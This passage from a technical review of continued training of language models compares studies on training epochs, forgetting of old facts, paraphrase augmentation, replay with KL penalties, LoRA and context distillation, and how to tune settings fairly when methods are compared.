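| 4 | 41 | 56 | 40 | 27 | 48 | 53 |
| 6 | 39 | 56 | 40 | 31 | 51 | 50 |
| 8 | 38 | 55 | 40 | 28 | 51 | 46 |
| 10 | 35 | 56 | 40 | 26 | 51 | 44 |

Perplexity fell steadily in all three models. Between the second and tenth epochs, it went from 8.28 to 7.65 in OLMo, from 11.66 to 10.30 in the smaller Llama and from 7.16 to 5.56 in the larger one. Recall did not follow the same pattern. OLMo's recall peaked early and ended below its starting score, and the larger Llama learned almost nothing. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that loss does not show when a model is learning or losing facts.

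They describe learning as unstable in every model, but that is too strong for the smaller Llama, which gained ten points by the fourth epoch and still had that gain at the tenth. They base the claim partly on a count of "acquired" people and places, those with a score of at least 60%. At every check from the fourth epoch on, five or six had dropped below 60% since the previous epoch. Each person or place has only ten questions, so a single changed answer can move a borderline case across the threshold. This makes the turnover look more dramatic than the change in the average score.

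The recall score also mixes old and new facts. The questions come from the revised pages, but much of the content on those pages had not changed, and the models could answer 30–52% of the questions before training. A falling score may therefore mean a model is losing new facts, old ones or both.

Scores on the general tests began to fall in the first epoch, and part of the decline may come from a change in how the models answer. The prompt is an instruction to reply with one letter, and a program takes the first valid letter in the reply. The raw Wikipedia text used for training contains no such exchanges. After ten epochs the smaller Llama got 24% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, so it may have stopped following the instruction. The average is also noisy because half of it comes from a social reasoning test with only 100 questions.

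Mousavi and colleagues chose their learning rates, 1e-4 for the Llamas and 1e-5 for OLMo, because these gave lower perplexity in preliminary runs. If perplexity is a bad guide to learning facts, as they argue, the models might have learned more at other rates.

### One hundred epochs on 100 pages

To find out whether the models needed more training, Mousavi and colleagues trained the smaller Llama for 100 epochs on only the 100 main pages. Recall peaked at 37–38% between the third and fifth epochs, then fell to 20–23%, below the 30% the model scored with no update. Scores on the general tests dropped from 50% to under 30% within ten epochs and did not recover.

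A hundred passes over 100 pages is 10,000 page readings, about the same as one epoch on the full 9,171 pages. The main pages are probably longer than average, so this may be equivalent to a few epochs. But the same model trained on far more text in the ten-epoch run and kept its recall at 40%. The collapse must therefore come from repeating a narrow set of pages, not from the amount of training. This agrees with the T5 results and is better evidence, because the model, learning rate and questions stayed the same.

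To look for the cause, Mousavi and colleagues identified the 50,000 connections between components of the smaller Llama that matter most when it completes a sentence naming a country's head of state. After one epoch, most of the original connections had dropped out of this set, and the overlap kept shrinking. They interpret this as the model replacing the connections it uses to recall the facts instead of strengthening them. The test covers one sentence pattern and 16 countries, and three of the expected answers, Donald Trump, Karol Nawrocki and Catherine Connolly, took office after the date of the Wikipedia copies. It shows that training reorganises the model quickly, but not that this causes the forgetting.

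### What retrieval recovers

The models do much better on the same questions when they can retrieve the pages. The table compares the best trained version of each model with the original model plus retrieval, separately for subjects that appear more and less often in Dolma.

| Setting | OLMo 7B: frequent | OLMo 7B: less frequent | Llama 1B: frequent | Llama 1B: less frequent | Llama 8B: frequent | Llama 8B: less frequent |
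|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 33 | 38 | 22 | 60 | 44 |
| Best trained version | 56 | 42 | 50 | 33 | 63 | 47 |
| Retrieval from all 9,171 pages | 56 | 47 | 56 | 44 | 63 | 55 |
| Retrieval from the 100 main pages | 62 | 57 | 59 | 54 | 66 | 65 |
| Correct page supplied | 64 | 61 | 62 | 58 | 67 | 70 |

Retrieval did at least as well as training in every column, even though the researchers favoured training by picking the best checkpoint using the same questions. The models scored only 58–70% when given the correct page, so that is the realistic upper limit.

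In the table, OLMo gained seven points on frequent subjects and nine on less frequent ones, and the Llama models gained about equally on both. In absolute terms, these results don't support Mousavi and colleagues' description of the less frequent group as barely learning, or their claim that a subject's frequency is the strongest predictor of whether a model learns about it. The less frequent group appears not to learn because its subjects start much lower and need a larger gain to cross the 60% threshold.

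Frequency does matter when gains are measured against what the models could have learned. Training captured 43–50% of the gain available from the correct page for frequent subjects, but only 12–32% for less frequent ones. Every subject had to appear in at least 1,000 documents, so even the "less frequent" group includes Michelle Obama and Rafael Nadal. Obscure subjects may do worse.

### Seven epochs on six billion tokens

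Öncel and colleagues found that repetition did little good or harm. They trained Gemma 3 1B for about seven epochs on their 6-billion-token corpus, which made the run as long as one pass through the 40-billion-token corpus. The model averaged 0.52 on news questions, compared with 0.51 after one epoch and 0.46 before the update.

They treat the one-epoch and seven-epoch results as identical, which is nearly right. On multiple-choice questions about new events, the model scored 0.47 after seven epochs and 0.44 after one. Training for one epoch on the larger corpus also gave 0.47 on those questions. Reruns of other models differed by up to 0.015, so the 0.03 difference on this one type of question may be a small real gain or mostly chance. On questions about older events, the seven-epoch score was 0.01 lower in both formats. The basic arithmetic score fell from 0.53 to 0.50, and the average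 on general tests stayed at 0.47.

One epoch may have been more than enough. When Öncel and colleagues tested intermediate checkpoints of OLMo2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, scores levelled off within the first third of a single run. They recommend short runs repeated at intervals.

| Experiment | New text | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Questions | Effect of many epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, T5 | a tenth of the news, about 17 million tokens | 8 | 1e-3 | fill in the blank | more forgetting than in a longer run on more text |
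| Mousavi and colleagues, Llama 1B | 9,171 pages | 10 | 1e-4 (LoRA) | open questions | recall rises, then holds |
| Mousavi and colleagues, Llama 1B | 100 pages | 100 | not stated separately (LoRA) | open questions | recall rises, then collapses |
| Öncel and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B | 6 billion tokens | 7 | 3e-5 | true-or-false, multiple choice | almost none |

The disagreement is most likely due to corpus size. Gemma has about one billion parameters and can't memorise six billion tokens word for word, so it is still learning general patterns and widely repeated facts on a seventh pass. A model trained on 100 pages can memorise their exact wording within a few epochs, after which it has little left to learn from them.

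Overlap with the old corpus probably matters too, but only if it is broad. The crawls Öncel and colleagues used contain many old pages on all kinds of subjects, which may protect the model's general knowledge in every epoch. The Wikipedia pages in the Mousavi experiment also overlap with OLMo's pretraining text, but they cover only 100 people and places and related subjects, and OLMo lost ten points on the general tests in two epochs.

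The learning rate does not fully explain these results. T5 was trained at the rate that caused the most forgetting in its own sweep. But the Llamas' LoRA rate of 1e-4 was only a third of the best LoRA rate for Gemma, and OLMo's recall declined the most of the three Mousavi models even though its rate was the lowest. The batch size of two may have done more damage, since it means at least 4,500 weight updates per epoch.

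The questions also differ. Öncel and colleagues ask a model to judge a statement or choose an option, and the ability to recognise a fact survives later training better than the ability to produce it. Only about 1% of their questions come from articles in the training text, so repeating those articles has less chance to help. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time. A useful test would be to train a single model on the same 100 pages, mixed with increasing amounts of other text, and ask it both to recognise and to produce the facts.

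More epochs also don't fix a model that learns poorly for other reasons. In the runs by Kim, Lee and colleagues described earlier, late OLMo checkpoints still lagged behind early ones after three epochs.

### The same facts in different words

Once a model has memorised a sentence, it can produce the rest of it from the opening words, and further training on exact copies strengthens that sequence. When the wording varies, the fact is the main thing the versions share, so training has to strengthen something the model can use in other contexts.

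Chang and colleagues' insertion experiment repeated passages both as exact copies and as rewordings. Exact copies gave the larger immediate gain, even on probes that reword the passage or combine several of its sentences, but that gain usually faded faster. For the middle 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, the decay constant for memorisation probes was 0.25 after exact copies and 0.21 after rewordings. Across three checkpoints and three kinds of probe, forgetting was slower after rewording in seven of nine comparisons, faster in one and tied in one.

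By the end of the measurements, rewording had caught up with exact copies, and the two methods had produced similar total gains. The clearest advantage of rewording was that the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the original ones, whereas after exact copies it remained better at the original wording. Chang and colleagues suggest this is why removing duplicates from pretraining text produces better models.

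The advantage was much larger in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B, whose knowledge ends in September 2022, on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, either alone or plus up to 40 rounds of synthetic versions. They then tested it on 468 questions, with another language model grading the answers.

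Training on the articles alone helped only modestly. Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of paraphrases, and rose further when the paraphrases came from four different prompts. These were for text a toddler could understand, Wikipedia-style text, dense and difficult prose, and questions and answers. The mixture of all four was nearly as accurate as retrieving the whole relevant article. Without the question-and-answer prompt, which might resemble the test too closely, the mixture was about as accurate as retrieving short chunks.

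Plain paraphrases by Llama 2 itself worked as well as those by GPT-4o, so a developer doesn't need a stronger model to write them. Generating synthetic instructions from each article worked no better than using the articles unchanged, and it lowered scores the most on the seven tests of general ability.

The comparison changes both the variety and the amount of training text. At a batch size of eight, two epochs take about 30 steps on the articles alone and about 1,200 with 40 paraphrases of each article. Abonizio and colleagues did not train on the original articles for the same number of steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Scores on the general tests first rose and then tended to fall as the number of training tokens grew, although plain paraphrasing, which added the least text, showed no clear decline.

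O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues did match the number of steps in their experiment with twenty invented facts, and varied examples did much better. *Enhancing Knowledge Injection with Surrounding Backgrounds in Continual Training LLMs* (ICML 2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing 12 rewriting strategies on three models. A model needs enough exposure to a fact to learn it at all, but beyond that, variety matters more than quantity. Simple rewrites mostly taught the models which words occur together. The most effective versions contrasted the new fact with alternatives and connected it to things the model already knew. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but developers face a similar choice in continued pretraining, where ten different versions of an article are probably better than ten epochs on one.

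### Confident wrong answers

Long training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model more likely to hallucinate (state false things as if they were true). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on question-and-answer pairs about both facts it already knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before, roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts learned. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm, because by then the model had learned most of the familiar examples but few of the unfamiliar ones.

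Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies and found that hallucinations appear at the same time as knowledge. A model that has learned to give a specific birthplace for people in its training data also gives one for people outside it.

This creates a dilemma for CKL, since the unfamiliar facts are the ones the developer wants the model to learn. It is uncertain how far the fine-tuning result carries over, because question-and-answer training directly rewards a model for answering questions beyond its knowledge, while a news article only shows it more text. T5's answers do drift in a similar way. With plain training, T5 still named Satoshi Nakamoto as the founder of bitcoin after two epochs on the news, but it answered "Yuri" after the third and "Xiaobo" after the fourth. Exact-match scoring counts an invented name and an empty reply as equally wrong, however, so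 the benchmark can't show whether hallucination increased overall.

### When to stop

Because loss keeps falling while recall stalls or drops, Mousavi and colleagues recommend using the model's answers to questions to decide when to stop training. They did not test a particular stopping rule. One possible rule is to choose the checkpoint with the highest recall among those that lost no more than five points on the general tests. Applied to the even-numbered epochs in their tables, this rules out every checkpoint trained with ordinary LoRA.

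The rule would allow some checkpoints from a variant that penalises the model when its predictions move away from those of the previous epoch. For OLMo, the rule selects the second epoch, where recall is eight points higher and general test scores are four points lower. For the smaller Llama, it also selects the second epoch, where recall is five points higher and general test scores are five points lower. For the larger Llama, only training with a strong penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions meets the rule, and that gained at most one point. A developer with that model would do better to use retrieval.

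The final result should be measured on different questions from those used to decide when to stop training. Otherwise the best of ten checkpoints will look better than it is, because picking the highest score partly selects for luck. The separate questions should use wordings that don't occur in the training text. Öncel and colleagues likewise advise tuning on held-out questions from the period that matters.

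Checking once per epoch works for a few thousand pages but is too infrequent for billions of tokens, where a model may stop improving before the first epoch ends. A drop between two checks isn't enough reason to stop, because accuracy on old facts can collapse and then partly recover, as *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found. It is safer to stop only after several checks without improvement, and to keep the best checkpoint so far.

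The learning rate schedule complicates the choice of how many epochs to train. If a developer plans ten epochs and recall peaks after two, the learning rate is still high at the best checkpoint. Abonizio and colleagues found that two epochs worked best in their preliminary runs, and they fitted the schedule to that length, with warmup over the first epoch and decay over the second. A developer who finds an early peak can likewise repeat the update with a shorter schedule, then test recall again with the same questions, since the peak may move.

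## Can a model gain new facts without losing old ones?

A model can largely gain new facts without losing old ones if the training method helps preserve what it already knew. Plain training on new text does not, and changing settings such as the learning rate mostly increases learning and forgetting together or reduces both. Several recent methods have sharply reduced forgetting without reducing learning, but there is stronger evidence that they preserve general skills, such as following instructions, than old facts.

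### Moving along the trade-off or improving it

Suppose a developer has 100 old questions that a model answers correctly and 100 new ones that it gets wrong. The developer tries plain training at three learning rates, then two special methods.

| Run | New answers gained | Old answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, low rate | 10 | 4 |
| Plain training, middle rate | 20 | 10 |
| Plain training, high rate | 30 | 20 |
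| Method A | 12 | 5 |
| Method B | 20 | 4 |

Method A does nothing that a lower learning rate couldn't do. It seems to halve forgetting compared with the middle run, and its ratio of losses to gains is better (0.42 against 0.50), but it gains only 12 answers. Plain training at a rate slightly above the lowest would also gain about 12 and lose about five. Method B gains as much as the middle run and loses six fewer old answers, which no plain run can match. It improves the trade-off between learning and forgetting, as K-Adapter did on T5 when it learned about as much as plain training and kept more old facts.

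### Gains and losses rise together

When Öncel and colleagues counted changed answers, the models that gained many also lost many. They pooled 191 pairs of gains and losses across models, learning rates, training corpora and LoRA ranks. The two correlated at 0.68, with a best-fitting line of

forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

Gains and losses are both shares of all the questions in a set. On this line, an update that gains 25% of the questions loses 17.5%, and one that gains 10% loses 8.5%. Gains and losses are equal at 6.25%, so an update that gains less than that tends to lose more than it gains. Gains exceeded losses in 82% of the pairs.

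Öncel and colleagues summarise the line relating losses to gains as 0.6 correct answers lost for each additional one gained. This rate is right for each further answer but understates the loss over a whole update, because an update that gains 10% loses 0.85 correct answers for each one gained. They attribute the link between gains and losses to facts sharing weights, since plain training has no term that distinguishes weights holding old knowledge from free ones.

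The correlation is weaker evidence than a sample of 191 pairs would normally provide. The results tables list 40 updated checkpoints, 25 of them versions of Gemma 3 1B, and each checkpoint faced four sets of questions, so one model probably supplies several pairs. Pooling the sets also raises the correlation, because models usually change more true-or-false answers than multiple-choice ones. In the table for the best version of each of the six models, the 24 pairs correlate at 0.80. Within each set of six pairs, the correlations are only 0.40 and 0.49 for the two true-or-false sets, and 0.89 and 0.85 for the two multiple-choice sets. Guessing probably contributes too, since anything that disturbs a model's guesses raises both counts.

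Some models are far from the line. OLMo2 7B gained 26.0% of the older true-or-false questions and lost 9.3%, while the line predicts a loss of 18.1%. None of the runs used deliberate replay or a penalty against forgetting. The correlation therefore describes how much models usually lose for a given gain under plain training, and can't show that every training method would cause the same loss.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, found a similar link between individual items. They took everyday concepts such as "dog", kept their properties and gave them invented names, so that the model had to learn them afresh. They trained GPT-2 Large on these concepts and then on invented biographies. For each concept they measured the logit of the right answer, which is the model's raw score before it becomes a probability:

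learning = score after the concepts − score at the start

forgetting = score after the concepts − score after the biographies

Concepts with larger gains in the first stage tended to have larger losses in the second. This is partly because the model has little to forget about a concept it never learned. The correlation is also partly arithmetic, because the score after the first stage is used to calculate both the gain and the loss. If the three scores varied independently across concepts with equal variance, learning and forgetting would still have a correlation of 0.5.

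Another of their experiments is better evidence that overlap causes interference, because it varied the overlap directly. GPT-2 Large gave the right answers an average probability of 0.575 when it trained on a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, and 0.759 when it trained on a concept with the 100 least similar.

The strength of the link between learning and forgetting also depends on whether it is measured in a model's internal representations or in its predictions. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied knowledge entropy) trained models on sequences of classification tasks. In the internal representations, greater learning went with greater forgetting in all 150 configurations, with an average correlation of −0.74 (negative because their forgetting score falls as forgetting grows). In the predictions,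 the average correlation was only −0.13 and the sign varied. The 150 configurations are ten models scored in 15 ways each, and the researchers warn against treating them as independent.

### What a one-layer model predicts about penalties and replay

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analysed a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each word s in the prompt votes for each possible answer o, and the model adds up the votes:

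score(o) = Σ z(s) × y(o, s)

Here y(o, s) is how strongly the word supports the answer, and z(s) is the attention the word receives. Every training example moves the votes of the words it contains:

change in y(o, s) = η × z(s) × [(1 if o is the right answer, otherwise 0) − p(o)]

η is the learning rate and p(o) is the probability the model gave to that answer. The votes settle when the model's probabilities match how often each answer follows those words in the training text. Where they settle depends on the text and not on the weights at the start.

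If training continues on new text alone, the model ends up fitting that text and loses old facts. This happens only through words that the old and new texts share, because a word that never occurs in the new text keeps its learned associations. Suppose every John in the old text studied mathematics and every John in the new text studies law. Training on the new text makes the model associate "John" with law, which makes its answers about the old Johns worse.

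A regularisation penalty, like the one in RecAdam, adds a cost for moving away from the old weights θ*:

loss = loss on new text + (k ÷ 2) × Σ ω × (θ − θ*)²

The factor ω says how important each weight was for the old knowledge. According to Wang and colleagues, the penalty changes how fast the model forgets but leaves it heading for the same place. This holds only when some of the importance factors are small. Take a single weight whose old value is 0 and whose best value for the new text is 1, with a new-text loss of ½(θ − 1)². Training settles at

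θ = 1 ÷ (1 + kω)

which is 0.5 if kω is 1 and 0.99 if kω is 0.01. A strong penalty does move the end point. The researchers argue that, to protect the facts tied to a word, every one of the word's votes would have to be important, which doesn't happen in practice.

Their experiment supports their view. When they applied elastic weight consolidation, a well-known penalty of this kind, to a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, it slowed the early loss of old facts, but the model ended with about the same accuracy on those facts as without the penalty.

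Replay changes the end point because it changes the text. If a share α of the training text is new and the rest is old, the votes settle at

target share of an answer = (1 − α) × its share in the old text + α × its share in the new text

With 10% replay, the model associates "John" 10% with mathematics and 90% with law, and the rest of the name can shift the prediction towards the right answer.

The theory assumes linear attention, no feed-forward layers, plain gradient descent and attention weights that barely move while the votes change. It treats every fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and assumes the model has enough parameters for all of them, so it doesn't cover a model that is running out of capacity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture multi-layer models, although they checked several predictions on them. The theory also describes where training ends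 if it runs for long enough. A news update usually stops well before that, so a penalty could still be useful if it slowed forgetting more than learning.

### Replay when the old text is missing

A developer without the original corpus can have the model write a substitute. Wang and colleagues pretrained Pythia on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then updated it with 20,000 more. Before the update, it predicted the first token of an old person's attribute correctly 94.7% of the time when the fact was phrased in unfamiliar wording. Their method, STOC, takes the snippets of new text that receive the most attention and has the model from before the update continue them. When these continuations made up half the training text, the updated model scored 55.9% on old people, compared with 19.0% with randomly chosen snippets. It scored about 94% on the new people in both cases.

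Freezing the first six layers as well raised the old-people score to 59.1%, so the best mixture still lost more than a third of the old facts. With only 10% replay, the score was 22.0% with all layers trainable and 44.8% with six frozen. Replay helped Qwen2.5 0.5B much less on an existing set of factual questions, where its old-fact score was 37.5% with replay and 34.6% without. Its new-fact score was about the same either way.

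Replaying even a little of the original training text helps a model keep old facts. Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large recent real-world facts, then trained it on invented biographies while replaying a percentage of the earlier material. Without replay, its final accuracy on the real facts was 1.9%. Random replay raised this to 11.8% at a replay ratio of 1%, 60.9% at 10% and 82.5% at 50%. Choosing what to replay based on the structure of the model's internal circuits gave higher accuracy at every ratio, such as 69.2% at 10%. The ratio is the percentage of concepts whose training samples are replayed, so at 10% most of the facts the model retained can't have been replayed. Replay may therefore protect the model's general way of answering such questions as well as the particular facts.

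Replay needn't take the form of ordinary next-word training. A developer can instead keep a frozen copy of the old model and penalise differences between the two models' predictions on the replayed text. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over possible next tokens t:

KL = Σ p_old(t) × log(p_old(t) ÷ p_new(t))

The KL divergence is zero when the old and new models' predictions agree. If the old model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the new one gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19.

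Marek and colleagues, whose language-learning experiments showed that replay makes high learning rates safer, tested this penalty in their 2026 study. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Replaying text that the model generated from only a start-of-text marker preserved its earlier ability about as well as replaying real pretraining text. They also taught Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Because they had no access to Llama's pretraining text, they replayed text from another model's corpus. This almost eliminated forgetting when they used the KL penalty, but ordinary next-word training on the substitute text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn that text as well.

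Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) compared kinds of replay under matched conditions in *InstructReplay*. They fine-tuned three chat models of about 4 billion parameters on question-and-answer pairs from recent biomedical articles or technical documents. Before training, each model answered 9,600 general instructions once. The fine-tuning then kept the model's predictions on those saved answers close to the original ones. The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and subject, in percentage points.

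| What the model rehearsed | New facts gained | Average decline on five general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The new answers themselves, with a KL penalty | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Its own unprompted text, with a KL penalty | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| Answers supplied with the general instructions | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Its own answers to them, as ordinary training text | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Its own answers to them, with a KL penalty | 15.5 | 2.4 |

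The gain hardly changes from row to row while the loss falls by more than 90%, so the trade-off improves, although each step needs twice as many sequences. The result also shows that the loss consisted of the models largely no longer behaving as chat assistants. After plain fine-tuning, their typical answer on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20, because the training answers were short.

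The study provides much less evidence about old facts. The test closest to factual knowledge was MMLU, scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Plain fine-tuning lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while replaying the model's own answers with the KL penalty lowered it by 1.3. The other four tests resemble the replayed instructions, which included mathematics, code and instruction-following, so it is uncertain whether replay protects abilities that the instructions don't cover.

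### LoRA at a high enough rank

LoRA's rank limits how complicated a change it can make to a weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains 32,000 numbers, about 3% as many as full training. It trains 256,000 at rank 128 and 512,000 at rank 256.

Öncel and colleagues found that, on the news questions, Gemma 3 1B's best LoRA runs at ranks 128 and 256 scored about the same as full training, while the best at rank 32 reached only 0.49. They repeated the test on Llama 3.2 3B, whose score on events after the cutoff rose from 0.484 to 0.540 with full training, 0.525 with rank 128 and 0.534 with rank 256. The differences among these three results are no larger than the variation between reruns. Scores on older events stayed between 0.530 and 0.537 in every version.

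LoRA did not improve the trade-off in these tests. It gained about as much new knowledge as full training and protected old answers about equally well. It saved memory but not time, because every sequence still has to run through the whole model. The developer can also undo an update by removing the added matrices.

Other studies are less favourable to LoRA. In the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, but both methods used a learning rate of 1e-5, and LoRA's best rate on Gemma was 30 times higher. Shi and colleagues gave LoRA ten times the learning rate of full training. It gained 5.1 points on new facts, a third as much as full training, and lost 13.7 points on general tests. LoRA lost 2.7 points for each point gained, compared with 1.8 for full training.

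### Context distillation

A model can usually answer a question about a document while the document is in its prompt. Context distillation trains the model to give the same predictions when the document is no longer there. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, introduced a version called DiSC that needs no questions and no generated text:

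1. The program picks a sentence from a document.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, predicts that sentence with all the earlier sentences in view.
3. The model in training, the student, predicts the same sentence without them.
4. The KL divergence between the two predictions is the loss.

An article might begin by reporting a museum's move to Leeds and later mention that visitors arrive at Leeds station. The teacher might give the second "Leeds" a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.02. Training pulls the student towards 0.6, which it can reach only by storing something about the move. For words that the earlier sentences don't help to predict, the two models mostly agree, so training changes the student little. Ordinary training would instead push the probability of every word in the article towards 1, including words that only reflect its style.

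Because of this design, the teacher can pass on a fact only if it helps to predict a later sentence, so the teacher cannot pass on a fact that appears only at the very end of a document.

Padmanabhan and colleagues trained four chat models for one epoch on 5,000 synthetic news-style passages about changes in the world. They tested the models on the new facts with 500 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included the outdated answers. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B, in percent.

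| Run | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning at the rate best for new facts | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16, same rate | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning at a lower rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

For the last two rows, the researchers chose the learning rate that taught the most new facts while losing no more than about five points on any of the three skills. Plain fine-tuning at a lower rate did slightly better than LoRA in all four columns. LoRA seems to protect the model well when it is compared only with the row above it, so it was like method A in the example at the start. The comparison between LoRA and plain fine-tuning came out the same way on Llama 3.1 8B but was mixed on the other two models.

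DiSC behaved more like method B. With it, Qwen2.5 7B scored eight points higher on new facts than in the run with the lower learning rate. Losses in instruction following and mathematics were similar, but the code score was five points lower. Under the same limit on losses, DiSC beat plain fine-tuning on new facts by 11 points on Llama 3.1 8B, about five on Qwen3 8B and about four on Qwen2.5 3B.

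### Starting from a less heavily pretrained model

A model can also run out of storage capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so one with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained such a model on 100 billion tokens of text, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and compared it with one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained both on Spanish while penalising changes in their predictions on self-generated text. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and when the penalty was strong, it did not reach the Spanish target within 100 epochs.

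Among models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Replay had a larger effect than size and almost eliminated forgetting across the models tested.

The evidence from full-sized models is suggestive but confounded. Öncel and colleagues saw that more heavily pretrained models mostly gained less, and the table gives the full ranking. The correlation was −0.63, and one this strong would arise by chance about one time in six.

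| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Gain on events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 555 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 |
| OLMo2 1B | 2,740 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 |

The OLMo2 pair and the Llama 3.2 pair are cleaner comparisons, because the models in each pair trained on the same number of tokens. In both pairs, the larger model gained more. But the larger model also saw fewer tokens per parameter, so the pairs can't show whether size or saturation is responsible. The knowledge-entropy experiments separate size from saturation better because they compare checkpoints of the same OLMo model, and the later checkpoints learned less and forgot more.

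Lightly pretrained models learn more easily but may know less at the start. Updating OLMo2 7B raised its average score on news questions from 0.53 to 0.60, which is what Llama 3.1 8B scored without an update. Heavily pretrained models can also learn without forgetting much. The Llama 3.2 1B model that learned Verilog with almost no loss of old knowledge is the instruction-tuned version of the most saturated model in the table.

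### Forgetting in web-scale updates and in small ones

Öncel and colleagues regard forgetting as a modest, recurring downside of updating a model, and their average scores support this view. On the 13 general tests, the 90% confidence interval for the change in score ran from −0.001 to +0.007. They also updated three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, guessing the knowledge cutoff and not tuning the learning rate. All three improved on questions from before and after the assumed cutoff. Old pages in the new crawls probably helped. Under the one-layer theory, those pages would change the solution that training reaches.

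Gemma 3 1B improved overall on the older true-or-false questions, but it lost more than a fifth of its correct answers. It had been right on 59% of the questions, and 13.1% of all the questions went from right to wrong. The overall gain may not help someone who relies on one particular fact.

On small corpora, the damage appears in the first epoch. One pass through 5,000 short passages lowered Qwen2.5 7B's scores by 14.9 points on instruction-following and 25.4 on mathematics. Shi and colleagues measured an average decline of 28.1 points after one pass through their 9,600 training pairs (300 steps of 32 sequences). Mousavi and colleagues also saw general scores start to fall in the first epoch of training on their Wikipedia pages.

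These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies started from different kinds of models. Öncel and colleagues updated base models, which had only been pretrained, while the small-corpus studies updated chat models, which had also been post-trained to follow instructions and solve problems. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had improved most in post-training. Across their seven general tests, the correlation between improvement in post-training and damage from fine-tuning was 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 for three of the models and 0.56 for Qwen3 8B. Skills that came from pretraining barely changed. Qwen3 8B even got better at BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems on which its base version had outperformed the chat version, as if fine-tuning were undoing the post-training.

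Updating the base model before post-training, as Öncel and colleagues did, avoids much of this damage. Padmanabhan and colleagues consider post-training too expensive to repeat for every update, and a developer who has only the finished chat model may not have the recipe. When post-training can't be repeated, replay or context distillation is worth using from the first epoch.

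## How should training settings be chosen when methods are compared?

In a fair comparison, researchers search for good settings for each method separately, allow each the same number of tries, and score the best settings on questions they didn't use in the search. They also repeat the final runs, because the difference between two methods is often no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. Few of the studies described so far do all of this.

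### Two methods that swap places

The numbers in this table are invented. Two methods each train a model at four learning rates, and the score is the number of new answers gained minus the number of old answers lost.

| Peak learning rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 10 | 2 |
| 3e-5 | 14 | 6 |
| 1e-4 | 9 | 11 |
| 3e-4 | 1 | 15 |

If a researcher tunes the learning rate for method A and reuses it for B, A wins by 8 points, but if they tune it for B and reuse it for A, B wins by 14. When each method runs at its own best rate, B leads by 15 to 14, a gap that a rerun could reverse. A sweep that stopped at 1e-4 would put A ahead by 14 to 11, but B's best result would be at the edge of the range, a sign that the range is too narrow.

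Which learning-rate schedule does better can depend on the peak learning rate, as O'Neill and colleagues found in their fine-tuning study on customer data. They trained Qwen3 8B with LoRA on two datasets at three batch sizes, using either a constant learning rate or cosine decay. At a rate of 1e-4, the constant schedule reached a lower validation loss in all six comparisons, by 0.018 on average. At 1e-3, LoRA's best rate, cosine decay reached the lower loss in all six, by 0.045. A constant schedule keeps the steps large for longer, which helps only when the peak rate is too low. Someone who tested the schedules only at 1e-4 would recommend the constant one, even though it does worse at LoRA's best rate.

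In the same study, the best learning rate for LoRA was typically about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so no single rate suits both. O'Neill and colleagues gave each method its own range of learning rates. Full fine-tuning then did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

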